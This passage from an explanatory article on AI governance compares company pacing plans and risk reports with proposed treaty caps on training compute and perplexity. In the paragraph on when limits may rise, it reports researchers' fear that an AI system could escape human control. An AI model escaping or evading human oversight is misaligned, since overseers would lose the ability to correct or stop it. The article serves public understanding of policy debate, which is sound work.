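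In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes Amodei's proposals for risk reports and outside testing but doubts they would constrain companies much. He thinks a determined company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Amodei's plan does include a serious penalty, since regulators could stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

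OpenAI's plan has no comparable penalty so far. Altman linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding," according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A company that trained past a shared limit would get a better model but lose some goodwill. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in training had a "real competitive cost."

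A voluntary agreement may also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals among competitors to hold back their products. Companies would probably want the government's approval before agreeing on a common limit, and the government could then ask for reasons before the limit rose.

### Treaties that cap training compute

Some researchers and campaigners want to go beyond company agreements and propose a treaty banning AI training that uses more than a fixed amount of compute. The caps they propose differ by a factor of a thousand.

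The lowest proposed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any later stage of training above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods would let a developer do more with the compute it was allowed.

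PauseAI, a campaign group, has used 10^25 FLOP as one criterion for identifying models that nobody should train until someone can guarantee their safety. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher training cap of 10^27 FLOP. He also proposed a limit of 10^20 operations a second for running a model, which would restrict how much computing a developer could use to get better answers from it.

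None of these caps is the first step in a planned series of increases. Aguirre wants to keep superhuman general AI from being developed, and the other two caps would stay in place until a developer could proceed safely. Any official change before then would more likely be a cut. A 2023 open letter calling for an AI treaty gave no figure, but proposed a procedure to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved.

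The companies' limits and the treaty caps would move in opposite directions partly because they measure different things. A compute cap, like the EU's threshold, has to fall just to hold ability steady. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, Aguirre's March 2025 cap of 10^27 FLOP would have needed to fall to about 4.3×10^25 by December 2026. At the lower estimate of 2.8 times a year, it would have needed to fall to about 1.6×10^26. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a cap that stayed at 10^27 would not have restricted them.

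A perplexity limit does not weaken in this way, because a more efficient method that produces a better pretrained model also lowers the perplexity score. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to compute for that reason. But perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, which a compute cap can count, as the one from Scher and colleagues does. An agreement that used both measures would be harder to get around than one that used either alone.

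The larger disagreement is about when it is safe to raise the limit. The companies' plans, like gradual increases in a medicine's dose, work only if harm appears early and people can reverse it. Scher and colleagues fear that a system could escape human control, after which there may be no chance to lower the limit. They therefore want evidence of safety before any raise, which leaves open how researchers could get that evidence without building stronger models.

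US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Passing a safety test would not entitle a developer to exceed this limit, though a later Congress could repeal the law for any reason.
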